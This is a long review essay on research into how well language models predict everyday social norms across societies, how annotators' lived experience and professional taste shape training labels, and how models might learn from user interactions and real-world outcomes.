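| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

The last column gives a fairer comparison because participants could only answer in whole numbers. GPT-5 had a larger average error than GPT-4.5, but its estimates explained slightly more of the variation (91%). A model can be good at ranking behaviours by how appropriate people find them and still rate them too high or too low.

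The table shows five combinations that GPT-4.5 got badly wrong, with each model's error in points. A minus sign means the model rated the behaviour as less appropriate than people did.

| Behaviour | People's average | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | −4.70 | +1.13 | +0.13 | +0.70 |
| Reading in church | 6.43 | −3.70 | +1.62 | −4.08 | −1.51 |
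| Reading in class | 7.89 | −2.60 | −0.19 | −5.74 | −4.86 |
| Mumbling at the cinema | 4.00 | −2.73 | −2.08 | −2.75 | −2.96 |
| Kissing at the cinema | 4.57 | +2.84 | +2.96 | +2.18 | +1.54 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that some of these errors come from a lack of experience. Someone who has sat in a cinema knows that mumbling is the considerate way to talk there, but the word "mumble" usually has bad associations. Films and novels may also make kissing at the cinema seem more welcome than it is to people sitting nearby.

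The waving error is hard to explain this way, because it nearly disappeared in the newer models, which had no more experience of waving than GPT-4.5. The phrase is also odd, so a model has to guess what scene the participants pictured. It also has to guess with reading in class, which could mean following the textbook or reading a novel under the desk.

The models often made the same mistakes. The correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, depending on the pair. Some correlation is inevitable because the researchers compared every model with the same imperfect survey averages, but the reported standard errors suggest that this would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. The rest could reflect gaps in what people write about, or phrases that the models interpreted one way and the participants another.

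### Predicting the average and giving an opinion

The main objection to the comparison is that the models were estimating an average while the participants gave their own opinions. Suppose half of Americans would rate crying on a bus 3 and the other half 7. A woman who answers 7 may know that the country is divided, but her answer is still two points from the average, while a model that predicts 5 is exactly right. Her larger error doesn't show that she knows less about the norm.

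Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, thinks the test unfairly favours people because their own answers define the right ones. It does favour people as a group, but it helps each individual very little, since her rating is only one of about 40 in the average.

Strimling and colleagues argue that a rating is already an estimate of a shared standard, citing research in which people try to infer others' attitudes when they make social judgements. This is plausible when nearly everyone agrees, but less so for the most disputed combinations, where ratings were at least as scattered as random answers. It seems more likely that many of those participants were giving their own opinions than that they were all estimating one standard so badly.

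The study therefore shows that a model's estimate is a better guide to average American opinion than one American's own rating. It doesn't show that models predict that average better than people would if they tried. Researchers could test this by paying people for accurate guesses. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, used a similar method in a study of how people share money, paying a bonus to participants who picked the most common answer.

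### Ninety societies

Three members of the same team then tested whether models could tell how norms differ between societies, in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). They used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies that covered 150 combinations of 15 behaviours and 10 situations, rated on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. They asked GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to estimate each society's average rating of each combination.

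Within a typical society, the models were good at predicting which behaviours people found more appropriate than others, and their estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.83 to 0.87. But a model can do this well without knowing much about any particular society, because many norms are similar everywhere. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the survey researchers' own account, reports that people across cultures mostly agree about which behaviours avoid harm, keep formal occasions dignified and make sense in context.

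The models were much worse at predicting how societies differ on a single behaviour. For each combination, the researchers correlated each model's estimates for all the societies with the survey averages. The mean correlation ranged from 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6 to 0.33 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A correlation of 0.3 accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Random error in the survey explains little of this, since a model that gave every society's true average would have reached about 0.90.

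The models also made societies look too similar. Their estimates varied 43% to 49% as much between societies as the survey averages did. If two societies were a full point apart in the survey, the models would typically put them less than half a point apart.

This second result partly follows from the first. A forecaster who has little idea which societies are stricter should keep her estimates close together, because widely spread guesses would often be wrong. If estimates correlate with the truth at 0.3, their squared error is smallest when they vary about 30% as much as the truth. By that standard, the models' estimates still varied too much. Simply telling a model to spread its estimates further apart would therefore probably make them less accurate.

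The survey's samples were not nationally representative, and about 70% of participants were students. But when the researchers asked GPT-5 specifically about university students, the mean correlation between its answers and students' ratings was still only 0.30. A national average can also hide disagreement. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) report that people agreed less about scenarios set in their own country than about scenarios set elsewhere, and argue that no single national label captures people's views.

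In the 90-society study, errors tended to be smaller in more developed societies, but most of this pattern disappeared once the researchers allowed for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its average ratings varied. UMass Amherst (2026) describes a similar pattern for an older model, GPT-4o, which estimated people's overall moral concerns more accurately in Western countries.

The researchers also asked the models to rate the behaviours without naming a society. Three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own ratings for the United States. Claude Opus 4.6's ratings were closest to its ratings for Australia, with the United States second. But the ratings given without a named society were not especially close to what Americans said in the survey. Someone who asks a chatbot about manners without saying where she lives is likely to get roughly the answer it would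 give for the United States, which may not match what Americans think.

### Why kissing is easier than talking

The models captured differences between societies much better for some behaviours than for others. For GPT-5, the mean correlation was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for swearing, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other models.

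The survey asked people what someone who disapproved of each behaviour would think was wrong with it. The models were most accurate on behaviours where the objection people named was vulgarity. This held after the researchers controlled for how much societies actually differed, so larger differences alone do not explain it. The other objections, that a behaviour was inconsiderate or made no sense, did not predict higher accuracy.

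Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about cultural differences in vulgarity than about some other cultural differences. For example, travel guides warn couples not to kiss in public in some countries, but few writers compare how acceptable it is to read a newspaper at a family dinner in Poland and in Peru. If so, models learn only the norms that people think to mention.

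The evidence for the link with vulgarity is weaker than it looks, because it depends heavily on kissing, flirting and swearing. The link remained when the researchers removed one behaviour at a time, but they did not remove all three together. Among the other twelve behaviours, GPT-5's accuracy correlates with vulgarity at only about 0.3, too weak to distinguish from chance with so few behaviours. GPT-5 also did fairly well on eating (0.33) and listening to music on headphones (0.31), which few people called vulgar. The researchers did not measure how often people write about these behaviours, so their explanation remains a guess.

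If models learn what people remark on, their estimates should also reflect changes that people have remarked on. The researchers also compared the survey with one from 2000 to 2003, using 26 societies and 120 combinations that appeared in both, and asked the models to estimate norms now and twenty years earlier. Headphones had become much more common in that time, and earlier research had documented the change in how people judged them. The correlation between estimated and measured changes in norms was 0.24 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for Claude Opus 4.6. Without the ten combinations involving headphones, it fell to −0.08 for GPT-5 and 0.01 for Claude Opus 4.6.

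This roughly fits the explanation, although norms about headphones may have changed more than the others and been easier to detect. The results for the other two models fit it less well. GPT-5.4 showed no clear sign of having learned about the changes even with headphones included, while Gemini 3.1 Pro still reached 0.35 with headphones excluded.

The results are also relevant to Collins's prediction that an outsider will fail to keep up with a changing society. The models had access to text from both periods, yet three of the four got the direction of change right for only 46% to 52% of combinations, less than the 56% they would have gotten right by always guessing that people had become more accepting. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right for 65%.

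Questions in a society's own language might bring out more of what a model has learned, if people there mostly discuss their norms in that language. The researchers tried this for 16 societies and 30 combinations, and the mean correlations rose modestly, by 0.04 to 0.12. Participants in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models could recover the differences between the two countries, whether questioned in English or Arabic. Either people write little about those differences in any language, or the questions didn't bring out what the models had learned.

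The differences between societies follow a pattern, though. *Same flavours, different taste buds* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2026) predicted 88% of the variation in everyday norms across the 90 societies from three factors: how much moral concern a behaviour raises, what kind of concern it is, and how sensitive each society is to that kind. This figure isn't directly comparable with the models' weak correlations, because it includes differences between behaviours, which the models also estimate well. Still, it suggests that a few facts about a society could improve a model's estimates for many behaviours.

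### Whether people have to live with a norm to learn it

Strong theories of embodied learning imply that nobody can understand social norms without taking part in social life. The American results count against this if understanding a norm means predicting what people will say about it. Strimling and colleagues attribute the models' success to language alone, which is slightly too strong because developers also train chatbots on annotators' judgments. But annotators mostly judge answers to requests, and their judgments probably contain little about everyday behaviour such as belching in a lift.

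A more moderate theory, that people can learn norms from descriptions of other people's experience, fits both studies better. Americans have written a great deal about American life, and models estimate American norms well. The models do worse on differences between societies, especially for ordinary behaviour that seems too obvious to describe.

The 90-society study doesn't show that lived human experience would close the gap, because it didn't ask people to guess the norms of societies they had never lived in. A Swede might predict Rwandan norms about reading newspapers no better than a chatbot. In a typical society, GPT-5.4 was closer to the local average than 46% of residents' own ratings were, and Claude Opus 4.6 was closer than 82%. These figures ranged from 2% in one society to 99% in another, and they have the same problem as the American comparison, since respondents were giving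 their own opinions rather than estimating the average.

The results are therefore better evidence that models' training text lacks some knowledge than that acquiring it requires a body. Researchers could test these explanations by asking residents to describe how people in their society talk, read and bargain in public, then giving the descriptions to a model. If the model's estimates became accurate even for behaviours the residents hadn't mentioned, it would have lacked information that can be written down. If the estimates stayed poor even for the behaviours described, that would support the explanation that Collins and others favour. Feedback from people in their daily lives might fill some of the same gaps.

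### What happens after someone breaks a norm

Knowing that people disapprove of something is different from knowing what they will do about it. Most people think it is rude to take credit for a colleague's work, but a friend of the culprit might confront him, another colleague might gossip, and a stranger who overheard would probably say nothing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can predict such reactions.

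The researchers collected 450 everyday situations in which someone breaks a norm, and 871 Americans each rated three of them. Participants said what the norm-breaker would feel, and what observers would feel, would do and should do. The observers were close friends and relatives, acquaintances such as colleagues, or strangers.

The reactions participants expected depended heavily on social distance. Doing nothing accounted for 22% of the reactions they expected from close friends and relatives, 38% from acquaintances and 60% from strangers. Verbal or physical confrontation fell from 35% for close friends and relatives to 12.5% for acquaintances and 8% for strangers. People seem to feel that they need some relationship with a person before they can tell her off.

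The six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, predicted more punishment than people did, with too much gossip and too many verbal confrontations. When asked what observers should do, the models shifted from gossip towards confrontation, while people still preferred restraint. The three commercial models and one of the three open ones correctly predicted more inaction from strangers, so they had learned part of the pattern.

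The models also underestimated shame and guilt, two feelings that restrain people. Participants expected close friends and relatives to feel these themselves, as a mother might when her son is rude to a waiter. They made up about 19% of the feelings participants expected from close observers, compared with 4% to 11% in the models' answers.

Rai and colleagues found that the models were worst at predicting whether strangers would react. They measured this with F1, which combines the share of expected punishments a model finds with the share of its predicted punishments that are correct. The lower score for strangers may be partly unrelated to how well the models understand them, because F1 tends to fall when the thing being predicted is rarer. The direct comparison of expected reactions is better evidence that the models are too harsh.

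Participants predicted how other people would behave in these situations, but nobody observed what people actually did. Rai and colleagues note that people often overestimate how much others enforce norms. If these participants did so, their predictions were already too harsh, and the models exaggerated them further. Some scenarios also had only three raters, who often disagreed, particularly about emotions.

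One explanation the researchers suggest is that people write more about outrage than about restraint. Someone who shouts at a queue-jumper is probably more likely to tell the story online than someone who sighs and looks at her phone. As with the gaps between societies, models would be missing what people do without mentioning it. But preference-based training could also be the cause, for instance if annotators preferred answers that took a firm moral position. The researchers did not test models from before that stage, so they could not tell which explanation was right.

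Because of this error, someone who asks a chatbot how her colleagues will react to an embarrassing mistake may expect gossip and confrontation when most of them would let it pass. Rai and colleagues worry that if many people received such answers, they would come to believe their communities are less tolerant than they really are. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) raised a related concern about Delphi, arguing that a model that produces moral judgements can't avoid creating and reinforcing norms. The risk is plausible, but neither paper has measured it.

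### Norms for people and norms for AI

Chatbots increasingly act on people's behalf, so their behavior also matters. Haggstrom points out that the American study tested whether models know social norms, not whether they follow them. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's comparison with the examinations of imperial China, in which candidates for office wrote essays about Confucian ethics. A candidate who wrote a good essay knew what the examiners wanted to hear, but he could still become a corrupt official.

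A model that followed every norm it learned from surveys about people might still behave in ways people dislike, because people may expect something different from an AI. Niszczota and Antoniou tested this with 1,153 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about someone dividing £10 with a stranger, who had to accept the split. Some read that the person chose the split herself, and others read that she let a language model choose it. Participants rated all eleven possible splits in whole pounds and could earn a bonus for matching the most common answer.

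Both groups rated an equal split the most appropriate. But eight of the eleven splits, including the equal one, got lower ratings when the model had chosen them. The exceptions were the three most generous splits, in which the stranger got £8 or more. The differences were small, at most about a third of the gap between neighbouring answers such as "somewhat appropriate" and "very appropriate". A system trained only on ratings of people's choices would therefore have identified the most appropriate split but overestimated how appropriate people would find it when a model chose it.

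A second experiment, with 1,505 Americans, used a game in which one player offers to split some money and the other can reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. Participants judged it about as appropriate for a language model to reject a person's offer as for a person to do so. They found it no more acceptable to reject a low offer from a model than one from a person, but more acceptable to reject an offer of more than half the money if a model had made it. The researchers suggest that people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it represents.

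These results may reflect disapproval of the person as well as the model. In the first experiment, a person who used the model had avoided making the decision herself, and participants might have objected just as much if she had handed it to a friend. Niszczota and Antoniou did not include that comparison, so their study shows that the same split can seem less appropriate when a person leaves it to an AI, but not how much of the difference is due to the AI.

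## Judges who draw on their own lived experience

If models learn mainly the norms that people think to write down, developers could try to fill the gaps by asking people who have lived with a norm to judge examples. Annotators usually work differently. Someone who labels hate speech, for example, applies a guideline's definition to each post and tries to keep her own past out of her answer because it looks like a source of bias. Whether she should depends on why her judgment counts.

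### Why an annotator's verdict counts

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possible reasons to use annotators' judgements in training. Annotators may extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They may provide evidence, for example about whether a drug dose is safe or what a community finds offensive. Or they may have authority, meaning that a representative group's decision gives the company a reason to act even if there was no correct answer to find.

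Suppose someone posts that hospitals can't keep up, then adds, "At some point we have to ask who this country is actually for." The remark could be a complaint about funding or a hint that migrants don't belong. A company asks eleven annotators whether it is harmful, and seven say yes.

If the annotators are extending the designers' judgement, the company should recruit people who tend to answer as its staff would, and ask them which label best fits company policy. It can treat the four dissenters as mistaken, or overrule the other seven if its staff think the remark is harmless.

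If the annotators are providing evidence about whether the remark really does harm, the company should look for people in a position to know. Coyne draws on standpoint epistemology, the theory that people in a particular social position can notice things that outsiders miss. The company would therefore want migrants among its judges, even if that made the panel unrepresentative. The majority's judgment is also some evidence, if the annotators judge independently and each is right more often than not.

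The company might instead want evidence about what the community finds offensive. It then needs a representative sample, as an opinion poll does. It should record that 64% of the annotators objected rather than round this up to "yes", which would lose part of what it wanted to know.

A panel with authority should also be representative, but the company would ask it whether a chatbot should be able to produce such a remark. Coyne compares such a panel to a small legislature. A majority vote is a common way to settle the matter, but it is easier to defend when the losing side could win other votes, and migrants might lose every vote about migration.

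Coyne recommends different approaches for different judgements. For offensiveness, annotators should usually provide evidence about community standards. For a chatbot's style, such as whether it sounds excited or neutral, Coyne leans towards the designers' own preferences, because there is no correct answer and the product is theirs. For political controversies, Coyne recommends a panel with authority.

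Developers often mix different views of the annotator's role without saying so. In 2022 OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning a model to their own preferences, and they generally rejected annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Yet they also asked applicants how well they could recognise sensitive speech about different groups, which matters only if annotators know something the researchers don't. They told annotators to check that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without explaining whose standard to use. Coyne suggests that such instructions may partly explain why annotators so often disagree.

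Some reasons for accepting people's judgments can be combined. We accept a jury's verdict partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because their members are ordinary citizens chosen at random. But a company contradicts itself if it claims that the public decides while it removes annotators who disagree with its staff. Coyne warns that such a claim can also make the company look less responsible for harm than it is.

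### A conversation before labelling

Researchers who favour perspectivist labelling treat conflicting judgements about hate speech as legitimate readings by people in different social positions. They want models to learn how judgements vary across a population, so they keep each annotator's labels and usually record the annotator's background on a form. In *Activating the Annotator*, Munir, Mothilal and Ahmed (2026) argue that the form is not enough, because a woman who ticked the box for migrants may not be thinking of her own migration when she reads a post.

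Their method, AXLE, is meant to bring such experience to mind before labelling starts. The participant first describes her connection to the topic and reads a short scene. For immigration, the scene is a town meeting about housing for undocumented migrants, where one group demands border enforcement and another hands out tea. She then answers a language model's questions about her life, one at a time, for up to five turns. The model is given seven subjects to explore without ever naming them, including where she grew up, her languages, her work and her closeness to the people most affected. If she gives a very short answer, the model prompts her for a specific memory.

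The model turns the conversation into a first-person story of at least 120 words. The participant reviews the story and can reopen it while she labels.

Munir and colleagues tested AXLE with 104 annotators living in the United States or Canada. Fifty-six labelled posts about immigration, 24 about religion, and 24 about gender and sexuality. Each person rated ten posts from 1 (not harmful) to 5 (clearly harmful), explained each rating in at least 50 words, and rated from 1 to 5 how relevant their identity or experience felt.

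The researchers used 30 synthetic posts, including the remark about hospitals. They chose posts that contained no slurs and could pass for ordinary opinion, but that someone with experience of the targeted group might understand differently.

Sixty participants had the conversation. The other 44 did the same labelling without the scene, the conversation or the story. Their introduction did not mention lived experience, and they described their connection to the topic only after labelling.

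| Measure | With conversation | Without conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average felt relevance (1 to 5) | 3.35 | 2.94 |
| Ratings of "not at all relevant" | 8.3% | 21.8% |
| Average harm rating (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.78 |
| Ratings of "clearly harmful" | 17.3% | 9.5% |
| Ratings of "not harmful" | 17.3% | 23.2% |
| Average entropy of harm ratings | 2.05 bits | 1.88 bits |
| Agreement on harm (alpha) | 0.066 | 0.111 |

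The conversation raised ratings of both felt relevance and harm. If it had no effect, differences at least this large would arise about 4% of the time for relevance and 3% for harm, so the evidence is moderate.

Entropy measures how evenly people spread their ratings across the five labels:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of people who chose label i. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same label, 1 bit if they split evenly between two, and about 2.32 bits if they split evenly among all five. Entropy was higher with the conversation for 20 of the 30 posts. In both groups, alpha was close to 0, the level expected by chance. This is unsurprising because the researchers had picked posts that would divide people.

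Agreement fell on only two of the three topics. Alpha dropped from 0.103 to 0.001 for religion and from 0.130 to 0.031 for gender and sexuality, but rose slightly for immigration, from 0.082 to 0.096. More than half of the participants worked on immigration, while the other two topics had only twelve people in each group.

### Did people recall their lives or follow a cue?

Participants who had just discussed their lives with a chatbot might have guessed that the researchers wanted to hear about harm. Munir and colleagues reply that such a cue would have pushed everyone towards the same interpretation, but the ratings became more spread out.

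This reply is weaker than it looks, because a cue that pushes ratings in one direction can also spread them out. Suppose six of twelve people rate a post 1 and the other six rate it 2, which gives an entropy of 1 bit. If a cue leads three of the people who chose 2 to choose 4 instead, entropy rises to 1.5 bits, even though no one lowered their rating.

The posts about gender are better evidence for the researchers' view. Their average harm rating hardly changed, from 2.94 to 2.88, but the entropy of the ratings rose from 1.74 to 2.11 bits, so some ratings must have been higher with the conversation and others lower. For posts about religion, the average rose from 2.53 to 3.33 while the spread stayed about the same, which a cue could easily explain. Those participants had read about a bakery that receives hostile reviews and calls for a boycott after celebrating a minority's religious holiday.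 This scene may have made the posts seem more threatening even to people who recalled nothing from their own lives. However, there were only six posts of each kind.

The control group read no scene and talked to no one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of recalling one's own life from the effect of reading about a conflict or thinking about the topic for another ten minutes. A better control group would read the same scene and then discuss something unrelated with the model, such as their journey to work.

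### Why recruiting by background did so little

The researchers recruited half of each group for a relevant background, such as having migrated, and half for the lack of one.

| Recruited for relevant background | Had the conversation | Felt relevance | Harm rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 3.51 | 3.16 |
| Yes | No | 3.20 | 2.88 |
| No | Yes | 3.19 | 3.08 |
| No | No | 2.68 | 2.68 |

People recruited for their background found the posts more relevant, but their harm ratings did not differ significantly from other people's. The conversation raised harm ratings more among people without the relevant background (by 0.40 points) than among those with it (by 0.28). This is surprising if the conversation works by bringing relevant experience to mind, since ratings rose more among the people who were supposed to lack that experience.

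Munir and colleagues looked for an explanation in 240 of the written reasons, from 24 participants. Annotators appealed to their own experience, group membership, or familiarity with similar talk in 21% of the reasons they wrote without the conversation and 51% of those they wrote with it. The share of reasons based only on the post's literal wording fell from 41% to 13%.

The researchers recruited people for each topic based on one aspect of their lives, but the conversation covered seven. Some heterosexual men, recruited because they lacked relevant experience of gender and sexuality, explained their ratings by their class and the region they grew up in. Among people without the relevant background, the share of reasons that mentioned any of the seven subjects rose from 10% to 48%. Everyone has a class, a home town and a way of speaking, and the conversation seems to have helped people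 draw on whichever part of their lives was useful for interpreting the post.

Munir and colleagues conclude that the influence of social position is more like a state that a task can switch on than a fixed attribute. This fits earlier findings they cite, in which demographic categories predicted a person's labels poorly and her previous labels predicted them much better. But their experiment does not rule out an effect of background. Among people who skipped the conversation, those with the relevant background rated posts 0.20 points more harmful, and a study this small could easily miss a real difference of that size. Recruitment was also imprecise, since seven of the 52 people recruited for their lack of direct experience said they had some.

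The researchers checked 12 of the language model's stories against the conversations and found that five contained something the participant's words did not support. In half of those 12 conversations, the participant had given mostly short, general answers, which left the model with little detail. Participants could reread the stories while labelling, so some of them may have judged partly from the model's version of their lives.

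The relevance ratings are self-reports by people who had just spent several minutes discussing their experience and may have felt they ought to find it relevant. The harm ratings are less prone to this bias, but the researchers chose posts that people were likely to rate differently depending on their background, and they expect smaller effects on ordinary posts.

The conversation also takes time and can be distressing. The median session lasted 51 minutes with it and 44 without it, and several participants disclosed discrimination or fears about their immigration status. A platform could reuse one story for many posts, which would reduce the added time per post. The study did not train a model on the labels, so it is unknown whether they would improve one.

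### Professionals paid for their taste

Developers who want AI with better taste usually recruit judges by profession. Mercor's *Writing Expert*, a job listing, offers novelists, journalists and essayists $75 to $100 an hour to review AI writing. xAI's *Model Behavior Tutor* advertises for someone to rank its chatbot Grok's answers and rewrite them for style. Fast Company Middle East's *The remarkably human task of giving AI ‘good enough’ taste* describes how the data company Surge pays poets to compare pairs of AI-written poems and comment on them. Professional judges draw on a kind of lived experience too. A designer, for example, may have spent years watching clients reject her work or visitors fail to find a button.

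Taste Labs has built a business on such judgements, starting with design. It launched publicly in June 2026 with $18.5 million from investors. Its network of contractors, TasteMakers, describes its members as designers, engineers and other makers who help AI systems understand taste, usability and creative quality. According to Newmoney.gr, the network has about 1,000 members, and the company already earns tens of millions of dollars. In Exame's *Com US$ 18,5 mi, startup brasileira quer ensinar bom gosto a IAs* (2026), a founding member says that designers compare the websites, presentations and apps that different models produce. He expects people to become checkers more than creators.

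Some of the network's work requires less specialised judgement. In *Image Description Writer*, TasteMakers seeks people to describe photographs in plain English and says they need no design background.

Catanzaro (2026) argues in *Kill the Slop* for choosing judges carefully. Her firm, Amplify Partners, co-led the investment in the company, so she has an interest in its success. She says several companies trained models on large amounts of feedback from general users and found that the models matched the feedback better but did worse in expert evaluations. Chakrabarty and colleagues found a similar split between experts and general readers of AI writing. But Catanzaro gives no figures, and a model trained on one group's preferences will often score worse with another group, whichever group has better taste.

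Taste Labs started its network with people it had vetted for aesthetic judgement and lets them nominate others. This avoids relying on job titles but still faces Hume's problem of identifying good judges without relying on their verdicts. Designers probably nominate people whose work they admire, so a network can come to share the taste of its first members. Agreement among members would then be weak evidence that they are right. Catanzaro acknowledges that nobody has a clean way to tell good judgement from personal preference.

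She also says that feedback from general users had pushed models away from the companies' "internal notions of quality". If a company wants experts because they share its own idea of quality, Coyne would say the experts are extending the designers' judgement. Coyne doesn't object to this in matters of style, but the company should not present the result as independent evidence of what is good. Nick Heiner of Surge told Fast Company Middle East that the outcome depends on the taste of the people who run the data collection as well as that of the experts. The people running the collection write the instructions and decide whose reviews count for more.

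Taste Labs treats only some disagreement as error. AI Engineer's *Thais Castello Branco*, a profile of the company's founder, explains that designers who disagree about whether elements line up may have found a mistake, while those who disagree about minimalism may have different tastes. Castello Branco would use programs to check objective properties and leave questions about context to people. This division is sensible, but many disagreements fit neither description. For example, one designer may consider a crowded poster badly laid out, while another thinks the crowding is central to the design.

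Anthropic was stricter when it collected researchers' judgements of AI-written research proposals. The researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, and Anthropic kept only pairs with high agreement. This gives a model a clearer signal, but it removes cases where people reach different verdicts because their experience differs. Munir and colleagues designed their study around such cases.

### When experience misleads

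A woman whose neighbour shouted "who is this country for?" at her may read the remark about hospitals as a threat, while a nurse on an overcrowded ward may read it as a description of her week. Both draw on their own lives, but neither knows what the writer meant or how often people use such words to attack migrants. A vivid memory may make each of them more confident but no more accurate.

How much this matters depends on what the company wants to know. If it wants to know what the writer intended, the two readings conflict and at least one is wrong. If it wants to know how the community reacts, both reactions are part of the answer, however unusual the experiences behind them. If it wants to know whether the remark can do harm, the first woman has noticed something that other people might miss, but the company would need to ask many more people to learn how common the harm is, because one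 migrant's experience cannot show that.

Lack of experience can mislead people too. Several annotators in the AXLE study gave a post a low harm rating because they had never come across the kind of talk it echoed. But someone who has never heard a phrase used as a threat has little basis for saying that it isn't one.

It is also unclear whether recalling her past makes an annotator's verdict more accurate. Most people who scroll past a post don't reflect on their upbringing, so a company that wants to predict ordinary reactions may do better with annotators who haven't been through the conversation. Those who have may be better guides to what the post could mean to the people it targets. Since a person's preference can depend on what she was just thinking about, a different opening scene might have changed the ratings. A description of a crowded hospital, for example, might have lowered them.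 Munir and colleagues warn that someone could use such a method to manufacture the ratings they want.

Professionals face a similar risk. A designer who once lost a client over a pink poster may mark down pink posters for years. A large panel would dilute such personal associations, but not a prejudice all its members learned at design school.

An ordinary reward model receives only the verdict, even when experience has made that verdict more accurate. A rating of 5 from the woman whose neighbour shouted at her looks the same as a 5 from someone who merely dislikes the tone. Munir and colleagues suggest giving models the annotators' stories along with their labels, so that a model could learn which experiences go with which readings. The model still wouldn't have had those experiences, but it might predict how someone who had would respond. Telling a model to answer as someone from a particular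 background is simpler, but 2024 research they cite found that this reproduces only a small part of the variation among real annotators. Newer models may do better.

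## Training on feedback from everyday use, outcomes and the body

Asking annotators to recall their own lives takes time, but people already tell chatbots about their lives when they ask for help with a eulogy or complain that a draft sounds nothing like them. Their reactions might teach a model some norms that nobody thinks to write down. Developers could also learn from what happens after someone follows a chatbot's advice, or from bodily signals. Metz and colleagues call feedback explicit if a person gives it consciously, as paid annotators do, and implicit if a system has to infer it from something else, such as a facial expression.

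### Learning from conversations

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot for a toast for her sister's wedding, reads the draft and replies, "Leave out the ex-boyfriend. His parents will be there." A paid annotator comparing two toasts would not have known about the parents. Her reply also shows that a wedding toast shouldn't mention an ex-boyfriend in front of his parents, something few people would bother to put in a guide.

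Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, looked for such replies in WildChat, a collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used GPT-4o to sort the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation and 40% made a new request. Another 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, such as a correction or an extra detail, and 4.8% repeated it without any. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. People who like an answer seem to leave or move on, so the conversations contain much more evidence about what users didn't want than about what they liked.

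The researchers, most of them at Meta, call their approach Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction. A language model first reads each user's past conversations and writes a short summary of the user's preferences, called a persona, which might include a liking for numbers and concrete evidence. Training then uses one of two methods.

In user-guided rewrites, the model revises its earlier answer in response to feedback in a user's message, and the revision is labelled as better than the original. Direct preference optimisation then makes the model more likely to write the better answer for a user with that persona. User-based rewards are used for requests that drew no feedback. The model writes 64 answers, an existing reward model scores them based on the persona, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers form a training pair.

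Users didn't judge the answers used for training in either method. They never saw the rewrites. They hadn't seen the "original" answers either, because the researchers replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from Llama-3.1-8B, the small model they were training, to avoid training on ChatGPT's text. A complaint about one toast could therefore be paired with a different toast. With user-based rewards, a reward model predicts what the user would have liked.

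To test the results, Jin and colleagues took 100 users and held back the last five conversations of each. OpenAI's o3 model read a user's earlier conversations, then judged whether she would prefer the new model's answer or the one ChatGPT had given her. The table shows how often it chose the new model when that model also received a persona:

| Training of the small model | Fits the user better | Better overall |
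|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewrites made without the user's feedback | 54.6% | 47.3% |
| Rewrites guided by the user's feedback | 62.5% | 54.9% |
| Reward model that ignores the persona | 54.2% | 48.4% |
| Reward model that uses the persona | 62.3% | 52.5% |

User-guided rewrites raised the overall figure by 23.6 points, but rewrites made without feedback raised it by 16, so the users' feedback accounts for only about a third of the gain. Ten people also compared answers, and they preferred the trained models' answers to the untrained model's 73% to 74% of the time. They too were guessing what somebody else would like, and they did not compare models trained with feedback against models trained without it.

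On AlpacaEval 2.0, a standard test of following instructions, the reward model that used personas produced a win rate of 77.9%, compared with 77.0% for the one that didn't. Information about particular users seems to help a model give responses those users like, without making it much better in general.

The approach also raised average accuracy on four reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the feedback did not come from everyday use. The researchers took 10,000 wrong solutions to mathematics problems, which people had already checked step by step, and simulated user comments such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". The result shows that a model can learn from a brief hint about where it went wrong, but the experiment didn't test whether real users give hints this accurate.

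Real feedback needed heavy filtering. User-guided rewrites improved the user-based score by 23.4 points when reward models had removed the poor examples, but by 2.5 points without filtering. Jin and colleagues count low-quality requests, harmful feedback and signals "misaligned with common expectations" as noise. A filter has to remove harmful feedback, but unusual tastes are also misaligned with common expectations, so it may discard some of the personal and local knowledge that made the conversations worth using.

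### Rewards from what happens afterwards

In most paid ratings, a person approves or rejects an AI system's action without seeing its consequences, much as a baker might judge a recipe without tasting the cake. Silver and Sutton (2025) call this "human prejudgement" in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They propose that AI systems should learn mainly from grounded rewards, which come from what happens in the world. For example, a person could report whether the cake was tasty, how tired she felt after exercise or how much her head still hurt.

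Silver and Sutton argue that prejudgement limits what a system can achieve, because the system cannot discover good ideas that its judges fail to appreciate. For example, if annotators dislike a new style of poster, training will steer the model away from it even if the public would have come to love it.

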